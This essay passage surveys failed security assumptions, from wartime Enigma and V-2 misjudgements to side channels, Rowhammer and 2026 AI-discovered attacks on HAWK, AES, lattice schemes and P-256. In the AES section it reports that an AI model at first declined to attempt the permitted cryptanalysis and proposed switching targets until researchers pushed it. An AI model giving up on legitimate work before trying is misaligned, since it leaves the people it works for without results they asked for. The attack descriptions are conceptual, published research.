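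On 7 December forty aircraft attacked with these torpedoes, which capsized the battleship *Oklahoma* and did most of the damage that sank the *West Virginia* and the *California*. The depth rule explains only part of the disaster, because nearly half of the Americans who died were on the *Arizona*, which a bomb destroyed. There were also other arguments against nets. But as long as the admirals thought that shallow water gave some protection, they had little reason to put up with an awkward net or to hurry the development of a better one.

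Even though it had pieces of the torpedoes, the Navy misidentified what had changed. It credited the large wooden tail fins, which the Japanese had used since about 1937.

### Lord Cherwell and the V-2

In 1943 British ministers had to judge whether Germany could bombard London with rockets. Agents reported trials at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast, and aerial photographs showed objects about 40 feet long and 7 feet wide. According to *Flying Bombs and Rockets*, a chapter from a history of the Royal Air Force, scientists could not see how anything so large would fly unless Germany had a fuel with at least twice the energy of cordite, the solid propellant in British shells and rockets.

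Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, suspected that the long-range rocket was a hoax meant to hide some other weapon. According to the military history website Weapons and Warfare, he reasoned that liquid fuel was unmanageable, so such a rocket would have to burn solid fuel. It would then need several stages, and its launch sites would be too large to disguise. Each step is fairly sensible given the one before, but they all depend on rejecting liquid fuel.

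The choice of fuel mattered mainly because of weight. A solid-fuel rocket burns its charge inside the casing, so the whole casing has to be strong enough to hold the pressure. A liquid-fuel rocket can carry its fuel in thin tanks and pump it into a small combustion chamber. The *Thomas Hawksley Lecture*, an account of British rocket work, explains that a fast rocket must consist of as much propellant as the strength of the metal allows. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, its final speed is

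v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

where u is the speed of the exhaust, m₀ is the rocket's mass at launch and m₁ is its mass when the fuel is gone. Cordite made up about a quarter of the weight of a British anti-aircraft rocket, while alcohol and liquid oxygen made up about 70 per cent of the German one. At equal exhaust speeds, the second rocket would end up about four times as fast. Range grows roughly with the square of speed, so it would fly about 17 times as far.

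The people who believed in the rocket also started by assuming solid fuel, which led them to exaggerate, according to another article from Weapons and Warfare. The National Archives' *Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943) put the weight at 40 to 80 tons. That is about what someone thinking of cordite would infer from the photographs, since a cylinder of that size packed with it would weigh 50 to 65 tons. *Extracts from the report by Duncan Sandys on German long-range rocket development* (1943) show that Sandys, the junior minister in charge of the investigation, assumed a powerful new fuel and expected railways to serve the firing sites. Officials estimated that ten-ton warheads landing on London every hour for a month would kill 108,000 people.

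Cherwell lost the argument, and on the night of 17 August 1943 the RAF sent 597 aircraft to bomb Peenemünde. For most of the next year, according to *The Long-Range Rocket*, a chapter of the British official history, attacks on the rocket programme concentrated on large concrete works in northern France. In July 1944 the bombing persuaded Hitler to give up launching from bunkers, but mobile crews could instead fire from small platforms set into a road. Photographic analysts would probably have missed these platforms if they had not known where to look.

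In June 1944 a test rocket came down in Sweden, and British officers who examined the wreckage found hints of liquid oxygen. When analysts reviewed the evidence with that in mind, most of its contradictions disappeared. On 10 August the scientist R. V. Jones reported that the rocket weighed about 12 tons and carried a one-ton warhead.

Within a month the authorities made another mistake about what was feasible. As Allied armies overran northern France and Belgium, the Vice-Chiefs of Staff decided on 6 September that London no longer needed to expect rockets. An intelligence officer at the air defence headquarters objected that a rocket could still reach London from western Holland. Launch sites were easy to build and hard to see, so the failure to find any there did not show that there were none. On 8 September a rocket fired from near The Hague killed three people in Chiswick, in west London.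 The defenders had positioned their tracking equipment to watch northern France, so it could not locate the launchers.

V-2s killed about 2,700 people in Britain. A better estimate in 1943 might not have saved many of them, since nobody could shoot the rocket down. Cherwell was also partly right, because Germany did have another secret weapon, the V-1 flying bomb, which killed more people in Britain than the rocket did.

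### Counting Enigma's keys

German forces trusted the Enigma cipher machine because it had a huge number of possible settings. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard that swapped pairs of letters, then through three wheels that turned as the operator typed, and into a reflector that sent it back by another path. With three wheels chosen from five and ten cables on the plugboard, the machine had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ settings. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, a publication of the US National Security Agency (NSA), concludes that this number gave German forces undeserved confidence. Ratcliff (2003) takes the same view in *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*.

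The number measures the work of trying every setting, and Polish mathematicians found a way to avoid that work in the 1930s. Operators chose a three-letter setting for each message and enciphered it twice at the start, so the first and fourth letters of every message stood for the same letter. With enough messages from one day, the Poles could list which fourth letter went with each first letter. Following these links from letter to letter produced closed loops. The plugboard changed which letters appeared in a loop but not the loop's length.

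The loop lengths therefore depended only on the wheels. The army used three wheels at the time, which gave six possible orders and 17,576 starting positions, or 105,456 combinations. That was few enough for the Poles to catalogue in about a year with the cyclometer, a device they had built to find the loop lengths. With six cables the plugboard had about 100 billion settings, but the Poles could work out the cables after they had found the wheel order and starting position. The lecture slides *How to crack enigma* (2022) identify separating the wheels from the plugboard as the breakthrough.

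The reflector introduced another weakness because it prevented any letter from being enciphered as itself. A codebreaker who guessed that a message contained a certain 20-letter phrase could slide the phrase along the ciphertext and reject any position where a letter lined up with itself. This eliminated just over half of the wrong positions before any further testing. British codebreakers built machines called bombes to test such guesses.

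The Germans had a clear warning in 1939, when they found decrypted German messages in captured Polish files, according to Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, an NSA history. Their review correctly identified the doubled setting as a weakness. But exploiting it would have required a special machine or a long punched-card operation, and they doubted that the Poles had managed either, though the Poles had in fact built special machines. The captured officers they questioned were too senior to know the method.

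In 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering each Enigma message setting twice, which closed the gap the codebreakers had found. They also went from six plugboard cables to ten, which multiplied the number of possible plugboard settings by about 1,500. The extra cables gave little protection against the bombes, which could test a wheel position without knowing how the plugboard was wired.

More warnings came in 1943. An agent in Washington reported that the Allies were reading orders to U-boats, and for nine days in August Allied forces appeared at every U-boat rendezvous. The German navy blamed radar and treason. It responded with measures against spies and captured key lists, such as secret code words known only to officers and, later, separate settings for individual U-boats. Meyer notes that although the diagnosis was wrong, these measures made the codebreakers' work much harder. The Germans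 never lost confidence in Tunny, a teleprinter cipher that the Allies were also reading.

German analysts had some grounds for confidence, since their own studies showed that the plugboard would resist every attack they knew. But they treated this as a finding about the machine, when it showed only that they knew of no way to break it. The Naval Submarine League reproduces a 1942 conversation between two German prisoners, in which a U-boat radio operator insisted that nobody could crack the navy's code. The other prisoner, a commando, replied that people always say that about their own code.

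### A quantum proof and a real detector

A mathematical proof gives much better support than a count of keys, but it covers only the system it describes. Quantum key distribution uses single particles of light, or photons, to give two people a shared secret key. In the best-known version, the sender encodes each bit using one of two settings chosen at random. The receiver also picks a setting at random for each photon, and the two keep only the bits for which their settings matched. An eavesdropper who measures the photons will choose the wrong setting half the time, and each wrong choice has an even chance of changing the bit. This makes about a quarter of the kept bits wrong, and the sender and receiver can detect the errors by comparing a sample.

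Physicists have proved such schemes secure against any eavesdropper that quantum mechanics allows, if the equipment behaves as the proof assumes. In 2010 Lars Lydersen and colleagues showed that the detectors in two commercial systems did not behave this way. The detectors normally respond to single photons, but under continuous bright light they ignored single photons and registered only pulses above a certain strength.

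An eavesdropper could use this to control what the receiver records. The eavesdropper measures each photon and sends on a bright pulse carrying the result. If the receiver has chosen the same setting as the eavesdropper, the whole pulse reaches one detector and registers. Otherwise it splits between two detectors, and neither half is strong enough to register. The receiver records only bits that the eavesdropper already knows, and the error rate stays normal. Half the pulses go unrecorded, but optical fibres and ordinary detectors lose most photons anyway. In 2011 a team in Singapore used this to copy an entire key over a 290-metre link without being noticed.

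The proof was still correct, and nobody had broken a law of physics. Manufacturers added countermeasures to their detectors, but researchers got round some of those too. In 2012 theorists designed a more lasting defence, a scheme whose proof makes no assumptions about the detectors. Both users send light to a station between them, and the key stays secret even if the eavesdropper runs the station. In 2025 researchers at Toshiba Europe reported using a variant over 254 kilometres of commercial fibre in Germany.

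Users still have to trust the light sources. The NSA advises against quantum key distribution for US national security systems, and in 2024 the cybersecurity agencies of France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden judged it suitable only for niche uses.

### Side channels

A side channel is a physical effect that leaks or alters information even when the design on paper is sound. The computer scientist Daniel Gruss gives a simple example based on timing. Many websites ask for a six-digit login code as well as a password. A program may check the digits one at a time and stop at the first wrong one. An attacker who can tell from the timing how far the program gets can find the code in at most 60 guesses, ten for each digit, instead of a million.

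*Every Threat Model is Wrong* describes this attack on virtual machines that Intel and AMD designed to keep secrets from the company whose computers run them. When researchers report such leaks, chipmakers tend to reply that programmers should write code whose timing never varies, or that the attack is outside the threat model. Gruss answers that ordinary software can't be written that way, and that the attack works whether or not the threat model includes it. Chipmakers sell these systems as a safe place to run ordinary software, so excluding the attack removes much of what customers pay for, even though chipmakers are entitled to limit what they promise.

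A side channel can also become dangerous without getting any faster. Leichter (2014), in *On threat models and progress*, recalls that older security textbooks accepted slow timing leaks because a thief could get so little through them. At one bit per second, copying a terabyte database would take about 250,000 years. But companies now keep encrypted copies of their databases elsewhere, and a thief who has one needs only the key, which takes just over two minutes to leak if it is 128 bits long.

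### Rowhammer

Computers keep programs apart by checking every request to read or write memory, so that a web page, for example, cannot change the operating system. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could alter memory it had no permission to touch. A memory chip stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, so the chip refreshes every cell many times a second. Reading one row of cells over and over makes the rows beside it leak faster, and a bit can flip before the next refresh. Kim and colleagues found such flips in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

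This effect, known as Rowhammer, gets past the permission checks because the program reads only its own memory, so even stricter checks would approve every request. In 2015, researchers at Google used the flipped bits to take control of a computer's operating system.

Manufacturers then built chips that detect heavily used rows and refresh their neighbours early. Researchers found access patterns that the chips failed to detect. Memory cells also became easier to disturb as manufacturers shrank them. In 2025 a team from ETH Zurich and Google flipped bits in all 15 of the recent DDR5 modules they tested from SK Hynix, a large manufacturer. Another team flipped bits in the memory of an Nvidia graphics processor, and ruined the accuracy of AI models stored there by changing a single bit.

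Newer memory standards allow chips to count how often each row is used. This should be much harder to circumvent, but owners can't add the counters to existing chips. Gruss favours storing a cryptographic check value alongside the data, so that flipped bits would slow the computer down without compromising its security.

### When defences share an assumption

Rowhammer undermined several defences at once. Web browsers confine the code on a page, operating systems separate programs, and cloud companies separate their customers. Engineers designed these as successive barriers, but all three assume that memory changes only when a program writes to it, so one physical effect can get through them all. An attack tree would show them as three steps for an attacker to complete, although they are closer to one.

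A safeguard can even become part of the attack. Intel's SGX protects parts of memory from the rest of the computer and checks that nothing has altered them. If a bit in the protected memory flips, the check fails and the processor locks the memory controller. An attacker who cannot read the protected data can therefore halt the whole machine by flipping a bit in it.

Gruss argues that in most engineering, a model that is more pessimistic than reality is safe to use, because nothing in nature seeks out the model's gaps. An adversary does, and can avoid the part of the system that the model treats cautiously. This is why adding cables to Enigma or tightening permission checks achieved so little. Strengthening a defence does help when the attacker is trying to overpower it. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine that found a 56-bit key for DES, then a standard cipher, by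 trying keys for 56 hours. Longer keys were a complete defence against that machine.

Defenders may also never learn that their defence has been circumvented. The torpedo attack on Pearl Harbor was obvious, but the British government kept its success against Enigma secret until 1974. The Singapore eavesdropper left the error rate unchanged, and a program that exploits Rowhammer makes only permitted requests. The best-known circumventions are therefore mostly those that caused visible damage, that governments later declassified, or that researchers carried out for publication.

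### A quick recovery

The Royal Navy recovered much faster from a surprise in 1939. That autumn a new kind of German mine sank dozens of ships in British waters. Minesweepers dealt with ordinary mines by cutting the cables that moored them, but the new mines lay on the seabed without cables, so sending more sweepers would not have helped.

On the night of 22 November a German aircraft dropped a mine on the mudflats at Shoeburyness, in the Thames estuary. Lieutenant-Commander John Ouvry and his team took it apart the next day. Its trigger was a magnetic needle that reacted to a ship's steel hull. The Navy began fitting ships with electric coils to cancel their magnetism, and by the spring of 1940 it had sweepers that set off the mines by sending pulses of current through the sea.

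The Navy could tell at once from the losses that the old defence was failing, and it learned why from the captured mine. It already knew the principle, having made magnetic mines itself in 1918, and it could treat existing ships without replacing them. German cryptographers had no clear sign of failure and no example of the method used against them. Computer makers understand Rowhammer well, but they can't refit the memory already in use.

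Defenders sometimes recover because they had underestimated what they could do. Leichter recalls that security experts once thought it impractical to stop attackers from flooding a computer with traffic, but assumed that few people would have a reason to try. Attackers found many reasons, and networks of hijacked computers made the attacks easy. Companies then had to defend themselves and found that they were able to.

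## What happens when a mathematical problem proves easier than believed?

Public-key cryptography lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key, even if someone is listening to everything they send. It also lets a browser check that a website is genuine. Both uses depend on calculations that are easy to do but seem very hard to reverse. For example, a laptop can multiply two 300-digit prime numbers in a tiny fraction of a second, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from the product. In RSA, one of the oldest public-key systems, the product is public, and anyone who finds the two primes can read the messages.

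A hardness assumption is the belief that nobody can solve a particular mathematical problem with a feasible amount of computation. It is not backed by a law of nature or a proof. A proof that factoring is hard would also settle the best-known open question in computer science, by showing that P does not equal NP. Cryptographers can often prove a reduction, which means that anyone able to break a certain system could also solve a certain mathematical problem. Users then know which problem the system's security depends on, but not whether that problem is hard.

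People have found only a handful of mathematical problems suitable for public-key cryptography, including ones based on factoring, elliptic curves, lattices and error-correcting codes. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on the blog Cryptography Engineering, contrasts public-key systems with ordinary ciphers such as AES, whose designers can scramble the data in whatever messy way best resists analysis. A public-key system needs a trapdoor, a secret that makes the problem easy for the person who holds it. This takes neat mathematical structure, which an attacker may also be able to use. Green thinks too few people have studied even the oldest of the public-key problems for anyone to be certain that no good attacks remain.

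### RSA-129 and SIKE

In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit product of two primes, now known as RSA-129. Ronald Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that finding the primes would take 40 quadrillion years. In 1994, about 600 volunteers found them after eight months, using some 1,600 computers connected over the internet.

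The volunteers used the quadratic sieve, a method from the early 1980s, rather than trying one divisor after another. It looks for two squares that leave the same remainder when divided by the number N. Take N = 1,649. Dividing 41² by N leaves 32, and dividing 43² leaves 200. Neither remainder is a square, but their product is 6,400, or 80². The product 41 × 43 leaves a remainder of 114, so 114² and 80² leave the same remainder, and N divides their difference, which equals 34 × 194. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, and 1,649 is 17 × 97.

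Rivest's figure was a bad estimate even for 1977. Within months, he and his co-inventors published a formula for the number of steps needed by the best method then known. For a number of this size, it gives about 6 × 10¹⁷ steps, or about 20,000 years at their assumed speed of a million steps a second. The volunteers' computers carried out roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁷ instructions, so the formula was in the right range. Most of the fall from 20,000 years to eight months came from more and faster machines. RSA's users could recover by choosing longer numbers, because the work of factoring on ordinary computers still rises steeply with length. A typical RSA number today has 617 digits.

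Longer keys could not make SIKE secure. This encryption system had reached the fourth round of a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency, to find replacement encryption that would withstand quantum computers. On 30 July 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, published an attack that recovered a key at SIKE's smallest setting in about an hour on one processor core, and at its largest setting in less than a day.

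A SIKE private key describes a long walk from one elliptic curve to another, with a few choices at every step. Finding the walk from its two ends alone still seems hard. But to make the system work, users also had to publish where the walk carried certain points of the first curve. Castryck and Decru broke the design by using those points to check each step separately, with a theorem that Ernst Kani had proved in 1997, 14 years before the design appeared.

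The estimate for RSA-129 was wrong about concrete hardness, which is the work needed at a size actually in use. The estimates for SIKE were also wrong about asymptotic hardness, which is how the work grows as the problem gets larger. It grew so slowly that no usable key would have been long enough to be secure.

### HAWK and seven rounds of AES

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported two attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme in the third round of a later NIST competition. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000.

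HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Its security depends on the difficulty of finding how one lattice maps onto another of the same shape. Earlier researchers had proved that an attacker could exploit a suitable symmetry of the lattice, meaning a transformation that leaves it unchanged, as a quarter turn does a square grid. They had not settled whether HAWK's lattice had one that an attacker could find. The plan of attack was therefore public but, like Szilard's chain reaction, lacked one component until the model found such a symmetry.

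For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work of an attack fell from about 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports a running time of about three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server. At the same rate, 2⁶⁴ operations would take that server about 28,000 years. HAWK-256 was only a practice challenge for codebreakers. The versions meant for use are also weaker than their designers had thought, but they remain impractical to attack.

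HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling the size of its keys, but its main attraction was efficiency, and they withdrew it from the competition. The attack relies on a symmetry particular to HAWK, so it casts little doubt on other lattice systems, but it is a reason to put less weight on two years of review. Green notes that the attack used tools specialists already had, only more thoroughly, and needed no fundamentally new mathematics.

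Anthropic had several copies of the model working together. The discovery almost stopped halfway when one of the two copies that examined the key idea rejected it as infeasible, but the other kept going and found how to exploit it. The person supervising them knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on managing the project.

The second attack concerns AES-128, which scrambles data in ten rounds. Cryptographers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has, and they already had attacks on the seven-round version. The best of these built a huge table in advance, then looked up fingerprints of the encrypted data in it, repeating one stage for each of the 256 possible values of an unknown byte. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint, which it named the Möbius Bridge, that is the same whatever the byte's value,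 so the stage no longer has to be repeated. The new fingerprint takes longer to calculate, but with other savings the attack runs 200 to 800 times faster than before.

The faster version still takes about 2⁸⁹ operations. The attacker must also get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ texts of the attacker's choosing, which would take more than a trillion years at a trillion texts a second. The attack breaks no more rounds of the cipher than earlier attacks did, so full AES still has a margin of three rounds, and confidence in it should hardly change.

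The model at first refused to try. It reported that there was "nothing easy to find" in the most-studied block cipher and proposed changing the target. A researcher told it that models tend to think the problem impossible and so don't attempt it. After several more such prompts and three days of work, the model had the central idea. The improvement it eventually found was modest, and its first judgement was a reasonable guess about easy attacks. But it made that judgement before any serious attempt, so the judgement was no evidence about what one would produce. Frisch had likewise written a review dismissing the uranium bomb shortly before he and Peierls did the calculation.

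Anthropic also described preliminary attacks on other weakened ciphers. The most striking was on LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of texts and 2⁸⁶ steps of work. Mythos Preview's attack needed fewer than 2³⁰ texts and ran in under an hour on a desktop computer. The gain was less than tenfold for three other well-known designs, Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1.

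Anthropic worked with academics at ETH Zurich, Tel Aviv University and TU Berlin on CryptanalysisBench, a common test that lets others measure how well language models can break a range of ciphers. Anthropic plans to use it to track how quickly models improve, and says that a year earlier they could not break even the most basic ciphers.

Checking results now takes longer than producing them. Anyone can test the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it recovers a key, but the AES attack is too large to run, and two Anthropic researchers took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that a week's work by the model was correct.

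### A lattice attack that is faster only in theory

NIST has already standardised two lattice systems to replace RSA and elliptic curves. ML-KEM sets up shared keys and ML-DSA signs messages. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The most prominent describes a new quantum attack on some of the problems behind both standards.

These problems are essentially simultaneous equations with small errors added. The equations 3x + 5y = 31 and 2x + 7y = 39 are easy to solve by eliminating one unknown, which gives x = 2 and y = 5. If small errors change the totals to 32 and 38, the same method gives about 3.1 and 4.5, because combining equations also combines and magnifies their errors. With hundreds of unknowns, the errors become too large for this method to recover the answer.

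A system with 512 unknowns and 512 equations has a table of 262,144 coefficients. To save time and space, ML-KEM builds the table from square blocks in which every row is a shifted copy of the one above, apart from some changes of sign. The width of a block is the ring degree, n, and the number of blocks across the table is the rank, k. The smallest version, ML-KEM-512, has a degree of 256 and a rank of 2, so its four blocks need only 1,024 coefficients. A lattice with this kind of repetition is called structured.

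All three versions of ML-KEM keep the degree at 256. The two stronger versions raise the rank to 3 and 4, giving 768 and 1,024 unknowns. Programmers can therefore write one fast routine for blocks of 256 and use it at every security level.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 researchers, saw drafts of Anthropic's papers two weeks before publication. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as roughly nˣ, where x is log n multiplied by a polynomial in the rank. If the rank stays fixed, the running time grows quasi-polynomially, which is faster than any fixed power of n but far slower than the exponential growth of earlier attacks.

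Such an attack can be much faster in theory but much slower in practice. Suppose the old attack takes 2^(n/2) steps and the new one takes n^(16 log₂ n).

| Ring degree n | Old attack (steps) | New attack (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²³⁰⁴ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²⁷⁰⁴ |
| 65,536 | 2³²⁷⁶⁸ | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ |

The new attack becomes faster than the old one at a degree between 4,096 and 8,192, where neither is feasible. At degree 256, the only one in use, the new attack is slower by a factor of 2⁸⁹⁶. Raising the rank does not lower the crossover degree, because a higher rank increases the exponent.

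The real attack is similarly lopsided. CIRG calculates that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest settings of ML-KEM and ML-DSA, even on assumptions that favour the attacker. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026) reports that 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has 302 digits. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) describes the figure as a number of qubits, the hardware units of a quantum computer, and adds that such a machine would need many more atoms than the observable universe contains. CIRG was counting operations, which a much smaller machine could carry out one after another, but 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them would still be far out of reach.

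The result still matters because the attack exploits the repetition in the blocks. In June 2026 someone had defended ML-KEM on the grounds that, at a rank of 2 or more and at the sizes in use, no known attack used this structure to do better than general-purpose methods. *Understanding lattice risks* (2026), a post on the cr.yp.to blog by the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein, quotes this argument to dispute it. Anthropic's paper does not contradict the claim as worded, since the new attack is useless at those sizes, but the claim is less reassuring now that someone has found a way to use the structure at all.

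CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon and says the key question is whether they will reduce the computing resources needed to break the actual standards. Some earlier impractical algorithms were followed by practical ones, and others were not. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time method for linear programming, which was too slow to use, and Narendra Karmarkar published a practical one five years later. But the asymptotically fastest matrix multiplication algorithms have been impractical since the 1980s, despite many improvements.

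Researchers who commented on the result differed mainly in how far ahead they looked. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that the attack matters only in a world with quantum computers larger than the Earth. Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas at Austin worried that later technology would exploit the weakness, given how quickly AI is producing discoveries in mathematics. Vaikuntanathan is right about the published attack, but someone encrypting a message that must stay secret for 30 years also needs to consider Aaronson's point.

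Anthropic took a middle position. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices but still ranked ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest public-key systems available. Its other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, whose tables have no repeated rows. Anthropic found no better attack on mainstream unstructured systems, quantum or otherwise, and CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence in their favour. That seems fair, since the same search did find something in the structured case, which makes it less likely that it found nothing here because it was a poor search.

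### Claims that fell apart

Some far more dramatic attacks on lattices have turned out to be wrong. On 10 April 2024 Chen (2024), in *Quantum Algorithms for Lattice Problems*, claimed a polynomial-time quantum method for estimating the shortest distance between points of a lattice to within a factor of about n⁴·⁵ in n dimensions. Aaronson (2024), in *That IACR preprint*, explained that the best factor previously achievable in polynomial time was exponential in n. Chen's method would have been an extremely big step towards breaking the main lattice systems, though it would not quite have broken them. Within nine days other researchers had found a bug, and Chen withdrew the claim.

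In August 2026 Daniel Simon of Amazon Web Services, whose 1994 algorithm helped inspire Shor's, posted a preliminary draft of *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem*. He claimed to solve a problem that earlier researchers had linked to lattices by a chain of reductions. If he was right, those reductions would give polynomial-time attacks on lattice problems in general. Aparna Gupte, Seyoon Ragavan and Mark Zhandry then posted a result that rules out his approach. In *Is Some Lattice-Based Post-Quantum Cryptography Broken?*, fprox answers "No!" and links to a refutation written for the proof checker Lean. Simon posted a revised version in October, but Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry have not withdrawn their result.

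In *New Lattice Cryptanalytic Technique* (April 2024), Schneier passed on a reader's reminder that earlier quantum algorithms for lattices had proved incorrect or had worked only in simple special cases. If one such claim in ten holds up, a new one from a serious researcher should raise the chance of a break to about 10 per cent, which is alarming for something so widely used. But experts found the error in Chen's paper in days, and replacing a cryptographic standard takes years, so waiting for them to check a claim adds almost no delay. Once they find a fatal error, confidence should return to roughly where it was before, but no higher, because the error rules out only that argument.

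According to Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy*, Anthropic published the main claims of its result in a form that Lean can check, which makes a hidden error like Chen's very unlikely. It was still uncertain how much the result mattered, even if it was correct.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A month before the lattice papers, AI systems overturned the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), one of the broadest hardness assumptions in computer science. ETH concerns the problem of setting n switches to satisfy a list of conditions, each of which involves three switches. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. Cleverer methods need fewer, but every known one still took a number of steps that grew exponentially with n. ETH held that every possible method must do so.

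OpenAI announced a proof that ETH is false on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic published its own at about the same time. Cook (2026) reported a simpler proof a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*. Researchers had used ETH to show that many other problems have no fast solution, and all those arguments now rest on a false premise.

Real puzzles are no easier to solve so far. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best algorithm uses a cleverer method than trying every combination only when a puzzle has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ switches and conditions. That number is more than 39,000 digits long, so the algorithm still tries every combination on any puzzle that would fit in a computer's memory.

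Cryptographers soon looked for attacks that build on the refutation. CIRG mentions recent, unnamed attacks on structured lattices that need no quantum computer and are separate from Anthropic's. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) sets out one such attack in full. The cryptographer Nigel Smart lists the author as ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting", and offers the document for mathematical review rather than as a practical attack.

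The attack rewrites the search for a key as a network of yes-or-no constraints and runs the new kind of solver on it. If the network has N connections, the attack takes time 2ˣ, where x is at most some constant times N/√(log N). This is a tiny improvement on exponential growth. With logarithms to base 2, √(log N) is about 4.5 for a million connections and reaches 10 only when N is 2¹⁰⁰. The document also assumes a theorem from other recent preprints, and it says that the solver's "astronomical" thresholds prevent any estimate of where the attack would become worthwhile. By itself, the document gives users of ML-KEM no reason to change anything.

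### P-256

The same line of work now extends to elliptic curves. P-256, a standard curve, protects much of the web. A private key is a secret number d, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed starting point to itself d times. The best general method for finding d from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ operations. According to Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách*, researchers in Bochum used the refutation of ETH in late October 2026 to derive a faster method for ordinary computers. For a b-bit curve, its expected time is 2ˣ, where x is at most some constant times b/(log b)^¼.

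This formula cannot show whether P-256 is in danger. If the constant were 1, breaking a 256-bit curve would take about 2¹⁵² operations, which is slower than the old method. If it were a third, breaking the curve would take about 2⁵¹ operations, and anyone with a few computers could do it. The Bochum paper gives no concrete estimate of the number of operations.

On 2 December 2026, the US government indicated that American AI companies had disclosed more serious discoveries. In a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies said the discoveries affect cryptography in current use, though not as an "immediate and widespread threat". In an advisory, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum cryptography at once.

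Neither document identifies a broken system. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. The advisory tells operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521, and it accepts RSA as a stopgap. Valsorda also infers that the attack runs on ordinary computers, because a new quantum algorithm would not be a pressing threat without progress in quantum hardware, and the agencies mention no such progress.

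The list of curves is weak evidence, because the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. The browser makers' reaction is stronger evidence. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) gives website owners until 15 March 2027 to replace certificates from any authority that signs with a P-256 key, after which Chrome will show visitors a full-page warning. Just over half of the web certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key, according to *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026). A company would be unlikely to cause that much disruption over an attack that worked only on keys far larger than any in use. But three months is a long time to keep accepting these certificates if attackers can already break P-256, and the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi sees no sign that the browser makers believe anyone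 can do so in practice today.

int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026) accepts that the curve is probably well below its advertised strength but points out that no public paper explains why. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the work has fallen from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁰⁰, which would still be safe for now, or to 2⁷⁰, which a rich government could afford.

In *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, Schneier (2026) was surprised by the advice because the post-quantum systems are relatively new and cryptographers have had less time to attack them. Age is normally a good reason to trust a hardness assumption, but the older system has a reported weakness serious enough for several organisations to act on, while the published attack on the newer one needs more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. On that evidence the NSA's advice is sound, although it replaces one unproved assumption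 with another.

The lack of a published attack is also becoming weaker evidence that none exists. For decades, people could reason that if a practical attack on elliptic curves existed, some academic would probably have found and published it. But int08h quotes a report in *The Information* that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told staff to stop using the company's AI on problems whose solution might break cryptography, including factoring and lattice problems. The old reasoning is less reliable if the researchers with the strongest tools stop looking or keep their results private. CIRG has asked AI companies to disclose their failures as well as their successes, including what they tried, which systems resisted and how much effort they put into each.

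## How should planners treat a machine that nobody has built?

A large enough quantum computer would break both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, using a method Peter Shor published in 1994. No known law of nature forbids such a machine, but nobody has come close to building one. Planners have to decide when to replace encryption that mostly still works, without knowing when the machine may arrive, if it ever does.

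### Shor's algorithm

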